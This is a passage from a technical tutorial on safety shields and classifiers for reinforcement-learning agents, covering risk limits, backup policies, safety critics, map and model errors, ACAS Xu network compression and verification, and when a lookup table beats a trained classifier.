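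A risk limit of 0.15 per action blocks the move from (2,1) into the gap, so the agent cannot cross on purpose. A limit of 0.2 allows both that move and the next one out of the gap. The designers have to decide how much risk the crossing is worth, because the map does not determine the limit.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how much this choice can affect an agent. In a second test, wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell, and the shield limited the probability of a crash within 20 steps. With a limit of 0, the drone took a long detour around a building. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone. At these two limits, it also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or a limit of 0. Lower limits led to fewer crashes during training.

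However, a limit on each action does not limit the total risk. In the grid, a limit of 0.15 still allows the agent to move up or down at (2,1), where those moves have a risk of only 0.02. The agent could repeat them, returning to (2,1) each time, until it slipped into the gap. All four actions in the gap are above the limit, so the shield would have to fall back on the least risky ones, LEFT and RIGHT. If it allowed both, the agent could go right and cross. Its total risk would be 0.2, even though the shield had blocked the direct route for a risk of 0.16. An agent with a large enough reward at the goal might well learn to do this.

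Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without also restricting some agents that already respect it. The shield in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* permits a risky action whenever the agent could still meet the limit by acting safely afterwards, so an agent that takes every such action can exceed the limit. A shield that tracked past risks would be stricter, but it is hard to compute and penalises the agent for risks that turned out well.

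In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) instead divide a total risk budget among the steps. If the allowed probability of failure over 1,000 steps is 1 per cent, each step gets 0.001 per cent. The total risk then stays within the budget whatever the agent does, but the shield has to be very strict at every step.

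### Who acts next?

When the agent moves from (2,1) towards the gap, it has a 0.2 chance of slipping up or down before it enters the gap. The calculated risk of 0.16 for this move applies if the agent never tries again after such a slip. If it keeps trying until it gets across, the risk is 0.2.

Every label that looks further than one step ahead depends on such an assumption. The calculations so far have assumed the best possible policy, that is, one that avoids the hazard whenever this can be done. Designers can instead assume that a fixed backup policy takes over, or that the agent continues with its present policy. These choices can give very different labels. On the track, they change the number of states that count as unrecoverable:

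| Who acts from now on | States that count as unrecoverable, of 40 |
|---|---|
| The best possible policy | 4 |
| A backup policy that keeps the speed for one step, then brakes | 10 |
| A beginner that always accelerates | 40 |

The first row gives the lowest risk because it assumes the best possible policy. Any other policy has the same risk or a higher one. If the risk is calculated correctly, labels based on a backup policy or the agent's present policy may therefore cause false refusals but not misses.

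Designers often choose a backup policy because they can check it easily. *The Safety Filter* describes model predictive shielding, in which a program simulates the agent's proposed action and then the backup policy. If the backup policy would bring the agent safely to a known safe state, such as standing still, the program allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over immediately. If the model is right, the backup policy is sure to work, because the program checked it at the previous step.

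The check needs no table of all states, so it is useful for systems too large for the counting procedure. It also works for a robot in a building it has only partly mapped, as long as its position and speed are known and it can always stop within the space it has already found to be free.

However, the shield also blocks actions from which only a better policy than the backup could recover. On the track, a backup policy that brakes one step late would rule out (6,3), although an agent that brakes at once can stop from there. The shield also becomes stricter if the program looks only a few steps ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli count a state as recoverable only if the backup policy returns the system to its known safe region within a fixed number of steps. Raising this limit allows more actions, up to a point, but takes more computing time.

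A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an accident is if the agent takes an action and then follows some policy. The term doesn't specify which policy. The Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) safety critic in *CrossSafe* (2026) estimates V, so it assumes the best possible policy. Many other critics learn from what the agent actually did next, so they assume its present policy.

One of these is SQRL, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, designed for environments where nobody has listed the dangerous states in advance but a program can tell when an accident has happened. Its critic learns from the equation

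Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

I(s) is 1 if an accident has occurred in s and 0 otherwise, γ is a discount factor, and E is the average over the next state s′ and the agent's next action a′. Since a′ comes from the agent's policy, a careful action will look dangerous if the agent usually does something reckless afterwards. In the extreme case of the beginner on the track, even braking at (0,0) would count as unsafe, because the beginner would then accelerate until it crashed.

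Srinivasan and colleagues recognised that training the critic on the agent's early, reckless behaviour could make it overestimate danger. They therefore let the critic block actions while it was still learning, and trained it on the resulting behaviour. As the critic improves, the agent behaves more safely, and the critic stops rating careful actions as dangerous. The critic first learns where accidents are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and then protects the agent in a harder task.

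SQRL was tested in simulation on three tasks. An agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, a four-legged robot had to run faster than before without falling, and a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. During learning on the harder tasks, the first agent fell into the lava only 1 per cent of the time. The four-legged robot fell about 5 per cent of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube least of all the methods but performed worse than an agent without a critic, which suggests that its critic was still rejecting too many actions.

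The lava task resembles the grid with the gap because a narrow bridge runs between the pits and the agent's movements are partly random. The agent took the long way round when the limit on estimated risk was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

The paper also proves that SQRL keeps the risk within its limit, but the proof assumes that every state without an accident has an action that can lead to another such state. This is false on the track, because all three actions at (9,2) lead into the hazard. The proof therefore doesn't cover environments with such states, although the algorithm may still work there in practice.

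Recovery RL uses a second learned policy alongside the critic. As *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) describes it, a task policy proposes an action, the critic estimates the risk, and a recovery policy acts instead if the risk is above a threshold. The recovery policy serves as a backup policy, but nobody has checked it in advance, and it may be poor at the start of training. *Bresa* builds on this method by checking the risk several times while the robot carries out each action, since noise or a moving obstacle can make an action dangerous after it has begun. This led to fewer safety violations than checking only once per action.

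A critic can still miss an unavoidable crash because it discounts future harm. Suppose an agent accelerates from (4,2) to (7,3) and then brakes as hard as it can, but is certain to crash on the third step. With γ = 0.7, the SQRL equation gives this action a value of 0.7³, or about 0.34, so a shield with a limit of 0.4 would accept it. The critic may also overestimate risk, because it assumes the agent will keep following its present policy. If that policy is reckless, the shield may refuse actions that are safe. Because of these two errors, designers cannot read the critic's output as a plain probability.

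This may be why the choice of threshold matters so much. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned critics with the true safe set of a simple system that, like the track, has only a position and a speed. SQRL's method found most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Sue and colleagues point to the same weakness in methods that give a fixed penalty for an accident, because discounting shrinks the penalty when the accident is far off and makes unrecoverable states harder to tell from safe ones. Their method makes the penalty larger the later the accident happens, so that in theory every unrecoverable state has a value below zero. They still recommend raising the threshold above zero in practice, because the learned values are not exact.

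Known hazard locations also make critics easier to train. According to Hsu and colleagues, a critic that receives only a 0 or a 1 learns slowly, because it gets no information until an accident happens. If the designers can supply the distance to the nearest hazard at every step, the critic can also learn from near misses.

If designers have a complete map and the environment is small enough, they can compute labels that assume the best possible policy instead of the agent's present one. These labels cause the fewest false refusals, but they leave no room for error. At (6,3) braking is the only safe action, so a classifier that accepts any other action there, even once, allows a crash. Labels based on the backup policy that brakes one step late would keep the agent out of (6,3). With these labels, the classifier refuses some safe actions, but from every state it permits, the agent can keep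 its speed for one extra step before braking and still stop in time.

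## What has to be true of the map for the labels to be right?

Every label so far came from a list of hazards and a set of movement rules. The calculation does not reveal errors in either, so designers have to check the assumptions behind them separately.

### A hazard missing from the list

The five-by-five grid with a gap in the lava has 10 unsafe state-action pairs. If the designers forget to list the lava at (3,2), the program labels the three pairs that lead into that cell as safe: moving right from (3,1), left from (3,3), and down from the gap at (2,2). It also treats (3,2) as an ordinary cell and labels four actions there, although no agent will survive to take them.

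A classifier that learns these labels perfectly will miss 30 per cent of the unsafe actions. If the test labels come from the same list, it will match all 84 of them and score 100 per cent.

To find the error, the designers need evidence from a source other than the map. In a simulator, they can put the agent in every cell, try every action once and compare the results with the labels. On this grid, fewer than a hundred trials would expose the missing lava. This works only if the simulator stores its hazards separately from the map. If one file supplies both the simulator and the labels, the agent will cross (3,2) unharmed in every trial.

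Real maps can lose obstacles through faulty sensing. *Probabilistic Trajectory Planning for Static and Interaction-aware Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) imitated this by deleting obstacles from a simulated robot's map, and warns that the robot may then behave unsafely. Designers can compare a map with new sensor readings, or add catastrophic actions to the list as the agent discovers them. But a second scan may repeat the mistakes of the first. If a laser scanner did not detect a glass door while making the map, the same scanner will probably not detect it during the check either. (A classifier that works from camera images can also overlook a hazard that is on the list.)

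### A map in the wrong place

Even a complete map gives wrong labels if the agent's position is estimated wrongly. Suppose the estimated row number is one too low. When the agent is at (3,1), the shield uses the labels for (2,1), where moving right leads into the gap, so it lets the agent step into the lava at (3,2). When the agent is at (2,1), the shield uses the labels for (1,1) and blocks the move into the gap.

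Designers can watch for events that contradict the agent's estimated position. If the agent hits a wall where the map shows open floor, or is unharmed when the estimate places it in lava, it must be somewhere else.

The hazard's position can also be uncertain. *An Integrated Localisation, Motion Planning and Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm in Belief Space* (2021) gives an example with a simulated robot 0.6 metres wide and an obstacle whose position had a standard deviation of 0.7 metres in each direction. A path based only on the obstacle's average estimated position would have led to a collision. A path that allowed for the uncertainty kept the robot safe with a probability of 0.99 at each point.

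### Safety margins

A common remedy for position error is to add a margin around every hazard on the map. If the margin is at least as wide as the largest possible error, any action that enters a hazard will appear to enter the hazard or its margin, so the error cannot cause a miss.

Marking the cells directly above, below, left and right of each lava cell as hazards adds nine hazard cells to the grid. One of them is the gap at (2,2), so the agent can no longer reach the goal, just as when the shield refused class 1 actions.

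This margin would also cover the forgotten lava at (3,2), but only because the map lists lava next to it at (4,2). It would not reach a forgotten cell with no listed lava nearby, so margins protect well against position errors but poorly against omissions.

Robots in real buildings have the same problem with gaps. In *Wavefront Propagation and Fuzzy Based Autonomous Navigation*, a path with a 5-centimetre margin went through a narrow gap between walls, while a 15-centimetre margin closed the gap and forced a longer route. With the smaller margin, however, the robot's obstacle avoidance kept interrupting the planned path. The paper recommends deciding how narrow a passage the robot should attempt, then choosing the margin by experiment.

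A more accurate model of the robot's shape can recover some of the lost space. *SCAN-Planner* (2026), a navigation system for four-legged robots, models the robot as two cylinders that turn with its body. It criticises planners that represent the robot as a circle. A large circle rules out passages that the robot could walk through lengthwise, and a small one risks collision.

Designers can also replace the fixed margin with a probability. *Multiple-Hypothesis Path Planning with Uncertain Object Detections* (2023) calculates the probability that a robot will fit between two obstacles, such as trees in a forest, when their positions and sizes are uncertain. Suppose a robot is 0.6 metres wide and the estimated gap is 1 metre. If the error in the estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the probability that the robot will fit is about 98 per cent. If the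 standard deviation is 0.4 metres, the probability falls to about 84 per cent. A fixed margin of 25 centimetres on each side would label the gap impassable in both cases, but a limit on the risk could allow the robot through in the first.

### Hazards that move

If a hazard moves after the program has computed the danger map, the labels will be out of date. One solution is to include the hazard's position in the state. With one moving obstacle on the five-by-five grid, there are 25 possible cells for the agent and 25 for the obstacle, or 625 combinations. A second obstacle raises this to 15,625.

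The number is much smaller if the program records only where the obstacle is relative to the agent. The obstacle can be at most four cells away in each direction, which gives 81 relative positions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses relative coordinates so that one advance calculation covers every obstacle of the same kind, and combines the results when there are several obstacles. But on the grid, relative positions leave out the walls and the lava, so the program needs a separate map for those.

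Both approaches still require assumptions about how the obstacle moves. Treating it as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the robot is safe only if the designers have not underestimated its speed. Sensing errors also matter. In the simulations of *Probabilistic Trajectory Planning for Static and Interaction-aware Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance*, robots succeeded less often when there were larger errors in the shapes, positions and predicted movements of other objects.

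Some hazards, such as a spill on a floor, don't move but can appear after the map is made. Computing a new danger map is quick, so the harder problem is noticing that the old one is wrong.

### Unknown rules of movement

Even with a correct map of the hazards, the labels can be wrong if the movement rules are wrong. The car travelling at 80 km/h needed about 31 metres to stop when it braked at 8 m/s². If it can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 62 metres. A program that assumes a dry road will label the car as able to stop 50 metres from a wall, when it is already certain to crash.

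The designers need to know only the rules that affect safety. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls even this a strong assumption, although most shielding methods make it.

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023), designers who want no risk at all must specify which states the program should avoid and which transitions are possible. They can leave the reward and the probability of each transition unknown, because any chance of harm is unacceptable.

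If the shield only has to keep the agent out of hazards, the model may include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. Suppose the designers of the grid don't know whether the agent can slip sideways. They should include slips in the model, because at worst the shield will needlessly keep the agent out of the gap, whereas if they leave out slips that do happen, the shield will let the agent enter the gap and fall into the lava.

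Carr and colleagues' own shields also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it cannot be sure of reaching its goal. This requires an exact list of possible transitions. If the list includes an impossible transition, that transition might look like a way out of a dead end, and the shield would then let the agent in.

### An agent that is unsure where it is

These shields work even when the agent cannot observe its exact state. A program keeps a set of all the states the agent might be in. After each action, it works out every state that could follow and discards those that do not fit the new observation. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

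For example, suppose an agent on the grid without slipping could be at either (2,1) or (3,1). Moving right is safe from the first cell but fatal from the second, so the shield blocks it. But moving up three times brings the agent to (0,1) from either cell, because the outer wall keeps it from going further. It can then move down two cells and cross the gap. A fixed margin would have prevented the crossing.

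In *SLAP* (2015), a robot used the same strategy, reducing the uncertainty about its position before going through a narrow passage. Designers can also set a limit on uncertainty. The planners in *Optimal Path Planning with Localization constraints* (2026) usually found a path even under a strict limit, because there were enough landmarks. Loosening the limit raised the success rate to nearly 100 per cent.

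Carr and colleagues tested their shields on six grid-based tasks, including avoiding moving robots and crossing an area with hidden traps. Averaged over the tasks, an agent using one standard learning method broke the safety rules in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield and in none with one. The shield also often made learning faster, but it made little difference in a task where the actions it blocked rarely led to harm.

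The agent was not safe by itself after training with the shield. When the researchers removed the shield abruptly after the first 1,000 episodes, there were an average of 1,867 violations during training. When they phased it out gradually, the average was 27.

The absence of violations shows that the method works when the model is correct. It is little evidence of what happens when the model is wrong, since the shield came from a model with the same possible transitions as the test environment. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu warn in a later paper, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (2025), that a shielded agent may break the safety rules if the environment's transitions differ from the model's.

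Their paper also shows how much more computation can be needed when the state is uncertain. In the task with hidden traps, computing a shield took about 10 minutes for a 10-by-10 grid and 105 minutes for a 16-by-16 grid. For a 20-by-20 grid, the computation timed out, but dividing the grid into smaller parts let it finish in 27 minutes. If the agent always knew its position, breadth-first search could label a grid this small almost instantly.

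### Learning the rules from data

Designers who accept some risk need to know how likely the transitions are, but a range may be enough. Suppose they know only that an agent in the gap slips to each side with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. They can assume the worst case, 0.15 on each side, and calculate the risk in the gap as 0.3. If more data narrows the range to 0.09–0.11, the calculated risk falls to 0.22.

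*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates such ranges from data. With high confidence, the ranges contain the true probabilities, and when they do, the shield keeps the agent safe during and after training. The shield becomes less restrictive as the ranges narrow.

However, a shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show that a blocked action is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield throughout training, so it has to consider exploration beyond what the shield allows, which creates a trade-off between safety and learning.

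Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, start with a cautious filter that avoids failures and situations where a learned model of the movement rules is very uncertain. As the agent collects data, the model becomes more certain and the filter allows more. In two simulated tasks, walking and balancing a pole on a cart, this method had about a hundredth as many failures as established methods.

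A learned model can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) proposes stopping the system when the filter can no longer keep the model's uncertainty below a threshold. Stopping suits a robot arm playing Jenga, one of the paper's examples, better than a car on a motorway.

### What the state leaves out

The labels can also be wrong when the state omits something important. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is usually safe but not during a gas leak. If the state does not record whether there is gas, the action has the same label in both situations, which is wrong in one of them.

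Assuming the worst does not always solve this problem. Suppose the state on the track from the previous section contains only the agent's position. At position 7, all three actions are fatal if the speed is 3, so a program that assumes the worst will label them all unsafe. Braking there is safe at any lower speed, but the shield would block it at those speeds too and have no action to substitute.

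If the same action in the same state has different results, the state may be missing information. The difference could also be due to chance, but if earlier events help predict the result, information is missing.

A hazard can be something other than a place. In one experiment in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a simulated running robot risked a penalty whenever it went too fast. Designers can list such a hazard as easily as lava if the state includes the robot's speed.

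Harm may also depend on how the agent reached its current situation. A robot might survive three steps in a hot room but not four. The designers can add a step counter to the state, which makes the calculation larger but leaves the method unchanged. It is harder to account for why the agent is there. A cleaning robot may be welcome in a bedroom only when the owner has sent it, so the state would have to include the owner's instructions.

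### Hazards that harm only occasionally

Some regions are dangerous but don't harm the agent on every visit. Somavaji NS and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in an area with circular hazards. In one layout, a large hazard lay on the direct route, and each step inside it carried a 0.05 probability of a penalty. Another layout had several smaller hazards, where the probability was 0.03 per step.

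The robot had to learn about the danger from these rare penalties. Three existing methods designed to avoid risk had average failure rates of 11 to 18 per cent in the first layout and 13 to 22 per cent in the second. The paper's method uses a statistical model of extreme losses to learn more from the few penalties the robot receives. Its failure rates were 0 per cent in the first layout and about 3 per cent in the second.

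Labels from accidents would usually miss this danger, because a robot that spends three steps in the first hazard has an 86 per cent chance of leaving unharmed. With a map, designers can label the whole region in advance.

But treating the region like lava may be too strict. If the chance of harm at each step is h, the risk of entering is

h + (1 − h) · p

where p is the lowest risk the agent can achieve after surviving that step. If each visit to a lava cell on the grid were harmful only 5 per cent of the time, an agent that never slipped could cross a one-cell band of lava at a total risk of 0.05.

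Designers need a good estimate of h to use this formula, and harmless visits are weak evidence that h is low. To rule out a 5 per cent chance of harm with 95 per cent confidence, they would need 59 independent visits in a row without harm.

### Forbidden outcomes instead of places

A software agent that operates a computer can do damage without moving to a hazardous location, for example by deleting the wrong file. For such an agent, designers can replace the map of hazards with a list of forbidden outcomes. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) used such lists in 45 desktop tasks. In one, the agent had to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history without deleting anything else. A program checked the computer's final state for violations, such as changed files or permissions.

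These checks can detect harm an agent has already caused, but they cannot label its actions in advance, because no simple rules predict what each click will do. Trying every action first on a disposable copy of the computer would not help with a payment or an email to another person. People therefore labelled each of a separate set of 324 actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, based on the user's instruction and what was on the screen.

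The best of the four classifiers tested used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a language model from late 2025, and labelled 80 per cent of these actions correctly. None of the four labelled more than 57 per cent of the actions from the 45 tasks with added hazards correctly. When the best classifier checked an agent's actions during those tasks, the number of tasks the agent completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

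For software tools, as on the grid, the right label depends on the state. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) gives each tool a risk level from 1 to 5 based on its name and description. Such a label can indicate that a tool is powerful, but it is the same whether the tool deletes a temporary file or someone's only copy of a thesis.

A list of harmful actions can be incomplete too. Annotators for *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) had up to an hour per website to find every action that changes something, such as posting a review or deleting an account. Any action they did not mark was labelled "safe" by default. After training on this data, one model recognised 76 per cent of high-risk actions, up from 20 per cent. Reviewers checked the labels, but a harmful button that both they and the annotator overlooked would, like the forgotten lava at (3,2), count as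 safe in both training and testing.

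## Why train a classifier if the map already gives the answer?

There is no good reason to train a classifier for a small environment that the designers know completely. The five-by-five grid with the gap in the lava has 80 state-action pairs, so a table of their labels takes ten bytes at one bit each. A program can look up any label in a single step, and the labels are correct if the map is. A neural network trained on the same table would take more memory and time, and at best it would reproduce the table exactly. A single mistake can cause an accident, as at (6,3) on the track, where only braking is safe.

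Sometimes the designers can use a formula instead of the table. Suppose an action on the track gives the agent speed v at position x. The agent moves v cells, then v − 1, and so on until it stops, for a total of v(v + 1)/2 cells. The action is safe exactly when x + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 9. This formula gives the right label for all 120 pairs, and it works on a track of any length if the designers replace the 9 with the last free position.

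A classifier could still be useful for four reasons. The table of labels may be too large to store or to search in time. The agent may not have the map when it acts. The layout may keep changing while the rules of movement stay the same. A planner may need a smooth function instead of a table.

### How quickly the table grows

Suppose an agent has four moves on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. If the designers add ten speeds and eight headings, it has nine actions, because it can slow down, keep its speed or speed up while turning left, going straight or turning right.

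| What the state records | States | State-action pairs | Table at one bit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's cell | 10,000 | 40,000 | 5 kilobytes |
| Its cell, speed and heading | 800,000 | 7.2 million | 0.9 megabytes |
| The same, plus the cell of a moving obstacle | 8 billion | 72 billion | 9 gigabytes |
| The same, plus the obstacle's speed and heading | 640 billion | 5.8 trillion | 720 gigabytes |
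| The same, plus a second obstacle of this kind | 5.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 576 million gigabytes |

Speed and heading alone don't justify a network, because the second table fits on a cheap phone. The main difficulty is moving obstacles. Recording only their positions relative to the agent makes the table much smaller, but sometimes it is still too large.

A network also only helps with storing the labels, which designers must compute first. The procedure for finding unrecoverable states goes through every state, which no computer could do for the last row. Designers can instead label a sample of pairs one at a time, for example by simulating a backup policy after each action. But if the robot can run that simulation fast enough while moving, it doesn't need a classifier either.

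### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, had a table that was too large. Each state has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. For each state, the table scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The scores aren't pure risk labels, because they also account for the nuisance of needless alerts, but they take up space in the same way.

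The original computation produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version that engineers had already thinned by a factor of 180. It still had 120 million states and 600 million scores, and took up over 2 gigabytes. To run on older aircraft computers, it had to be smaller than about 120 megabytes. Modern hardware can easily hold 2 gigabytes, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive.

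The network took up 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the table's size. Its advice differed from the table's in 2.02 per cent of the states, or about 2.4 million. The advice from decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed in more than 6 per cent.

The choice of training penalty made a large difference. In many states the two best options have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. When training penalised all errors alike, the network gave the same turning advice as the table only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. When training put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the order, it did so 90 to 94 per cent of the time.

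A single network took 50 times as long as looking up a score in the table. To fix this, Julian and colleagues trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. Running only the relevant network for each state took 3 per cent less time than using the table.

In simulations of 10 million encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters was 1,472 with an updated table and 1,846 with the first 45 networks. Two changes to the training lowered the networks' rate to 1,451. The difference from the table is small and may be due to chance, but the networks were not clearly worse. They reversed their advice slightly more often than the table, in 3.1 per cent of encounters instead of 2.7 per cent.

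A network can do as well as the table it copied, despite millions of disagreements with it, partly because the table is itself approximate. A real encounter almost never matches an entry exactly, so the system uses the nearest one. The network's scores instead change gradually between entries. In one simulated encounter, the network gave its warning seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision. The objection that a network can only add errors is therefore right for a grid, where every state has its own entry, but not for an aircraft.

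### What verification proved and refuted

Simulations cover only a sample of encounters, so they can miss a fault. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tried to prove statements about every possible input to the 45 networks. Each network has 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. If one knows which units are passing on their number, the whole network is a linear formula and easy to analyse, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex searches for an input that would make a statement false, and considers the two cases for a unit separately only when it has to. If no such input exists, the statement is true. (The program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its proofs are not completely watertight.)

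Katz and colleagues tested ten statements, some on a single network and others on most or all of the networks. They found no violation of seven statements, although the search for one of the seven ran out of time on four networks. They proved, for example, that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The search also ran out of time on an eighth statement, that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

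The other two statements were false. On 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the lowest-ranked option even when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The researchers considered this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The second failure was a real error, as one network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

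One of the proofs took more than two days. Verification tools have since improved, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed them only 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the same networks. Researchers still use the networks as a test case, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates bounds on the probability of a violation.

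However, none of the ten statements guarantees that the aircraft won't collide. Each concerns a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a series of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether a collision was possible by working backwards from the hazard, much as the danger map does. Their program starts from every possible near-collision and goes back one second at a time, keeping only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads there. If it reaches a state where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, it has found a route to a near-collision. To keep the number of states finite, it rounds each state before running a network.

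The program usually found such a route within a minute, and the original networks failed in the same situations without rounding. These failures occurred even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it when the networks turned it back. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded version safe only under narrower conditions, such as when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They checked the networks and not the table, so it isn't clear whether the compression caused these faults or the table already had them.

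*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also deals with whole flights. Its method either proves a controller safe for an unlimited time or lists all the situations in which the proof fails, and the paper applies it to collision-avoidance networks for aircraft.

### Keeping a list of the network's mistakes

If designers have the full table, they can find every entry that the network gets wrong and store the right answers separately. The program first checks whether the current state is among these stored corrections and runs the network only if it isn't, so its advice matches the full table at every entry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, using simplified, open-source versions of the aircraft system, one for turning and one for climbing and descending.

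The best networks had three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units and were right for at least 97 per cent of the entries. Together with the list, they took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for turning, and more than ten times less for climbing and descending. The complete aircraft systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified ones, so the method has not yet been shown to work at full size. It also guarantees nothing about states that fall between the entries.

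Christensen and colleagues deliberately trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is acceptable here because the network only has to memorise a table, but it would be a serious mistake for a classifier that has to work in new layouts. If the designers of a safety classifier can accept its false refusals, they only have to store its misses, so the list could be even shorter.

### Decision trees

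A decision tree is a series of questions about the state, such as whether the car ahead is less than ten metres away. Each answer leads to another question or to a result. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn shields into trees so that people can see why the shield blocks an action. The first tree correctly sorts every state into one of four groups: all actions are permitted, only some are, all exceed the risk limit, or the harm has already happened. Where the shield has to intervene, further trees give the permitted actions.

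The table shows the size of the trees for a simulated highway, where a node is a question or a result.

| Highway | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree for the whole shield | Nodes in the first tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 |
| Two lanes, changeable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 |
| Three lanes, changeable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 |

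The size of a tree depends more on how complicated the safety rule is than on the number of states. The shield for three lanes at fixed speed has more than twice as many entries as the one for two lanes at variable speed, but its single tree has only a sixth as many nodes.

The trees are so small partly because Rieder and colleagues supplied useful quantities to ask about, such as the distance left before the car gets too close to the one ahead. They report that another such quantity would have made the largest tree much smaller, but that finding it takes detailed knowledge of the task. On the track, the formula for stopping is a quantity of this kind, and with it a tree needs only one question. (A classifier given such an input would also get a nearly perfect score without learning much.)

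Trees don't suit every table. On a slippery grid with holes, they stayed small when holes covered about 4 per cent of the cells but grew when holes covered 20 per cent and were close together. The trees for ACAS Xu also did badly, although that comparison is a little unfair because they had to reproduce scores instead of a few groups and could test only the seven original variables.

### When the map is missing or keeps changing

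An agent can't use a table if it doesn't know which entry to look up. Suppose the designers train a robot in simulated buildings, where they know every hazard, and then send it into a real one with only a camera. They can compute the labels in the simulator, but the robot needs a classifier that can judge an action from the camera image. More memory wouldn't solve this problem, and the designers couldn't list all the classifier's mistakes, because nobody can check a network on every possible image. The need to judge actions from images is the strongest reason to train a classifier, but it rules out the exhaustive checks that were possible for ACAS Xu.

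A change of layout is a weaker reason to train a classifier, because if the agent receives the new map, a program can usually compute new labels, taking about a second for a million cells. A classifier becomes useful when this is too slow. The shield for three lanes at changeable speed took 50 seconds to compute on a laptop, and a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers more than a kilometre in that time. A classifier trained on many layouts could answer at once, but it would be useful only if it made few enough mistakes in layouts it hadn't seen.

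The need for a smooth function is the weakest reason to train a classifier. A program that adjusts a steering angle in small steps must calculate whether each step raises or lowers the risk, and a table of yes-or-no labels shows no difference until the label flips. But designers can store the safety value V instead and interpolate between entries, which requires no training. ACAS Xu doesn't need a smooth function, since it only compares five scores.

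Smoothness can even reduce accuracy where the right answer changes abruptly. The ACAS Xu table had a penalty that lowered some scores by at least 15 points at a sharp boundary. The network reproduced this drop badly, and its scores were also less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues had to remove the penalty from the training data and add it back afterwards with a formula. The edge of a hazard is also a sharp boundary, and it is where a safety classifier's errors matter most.

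### Choosing between a table, a tree and a classifier

An agent that won't have the map or won't know its own state needs a classifier that works from what it can observe. Otherwise, the designers should use the table if it fits in memory and they can update it as fast as the hazards change. If the table is too large, or if people have to understand the shield before they approve it, the designers should look for a formula or a decision tree and check it against every entry. Training a network on a complete table is worthwhile only if the formulas and trees are also too large or too inaccurate, and the designers should then store a list of the entries it gets wrong. If they can't update the table in time, or can't compute all of it, they may have to rely on a classifier without such a list, and can only estimate how often it will be wrong.

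## How is the classifier trained, tested and connected to the learning agent?

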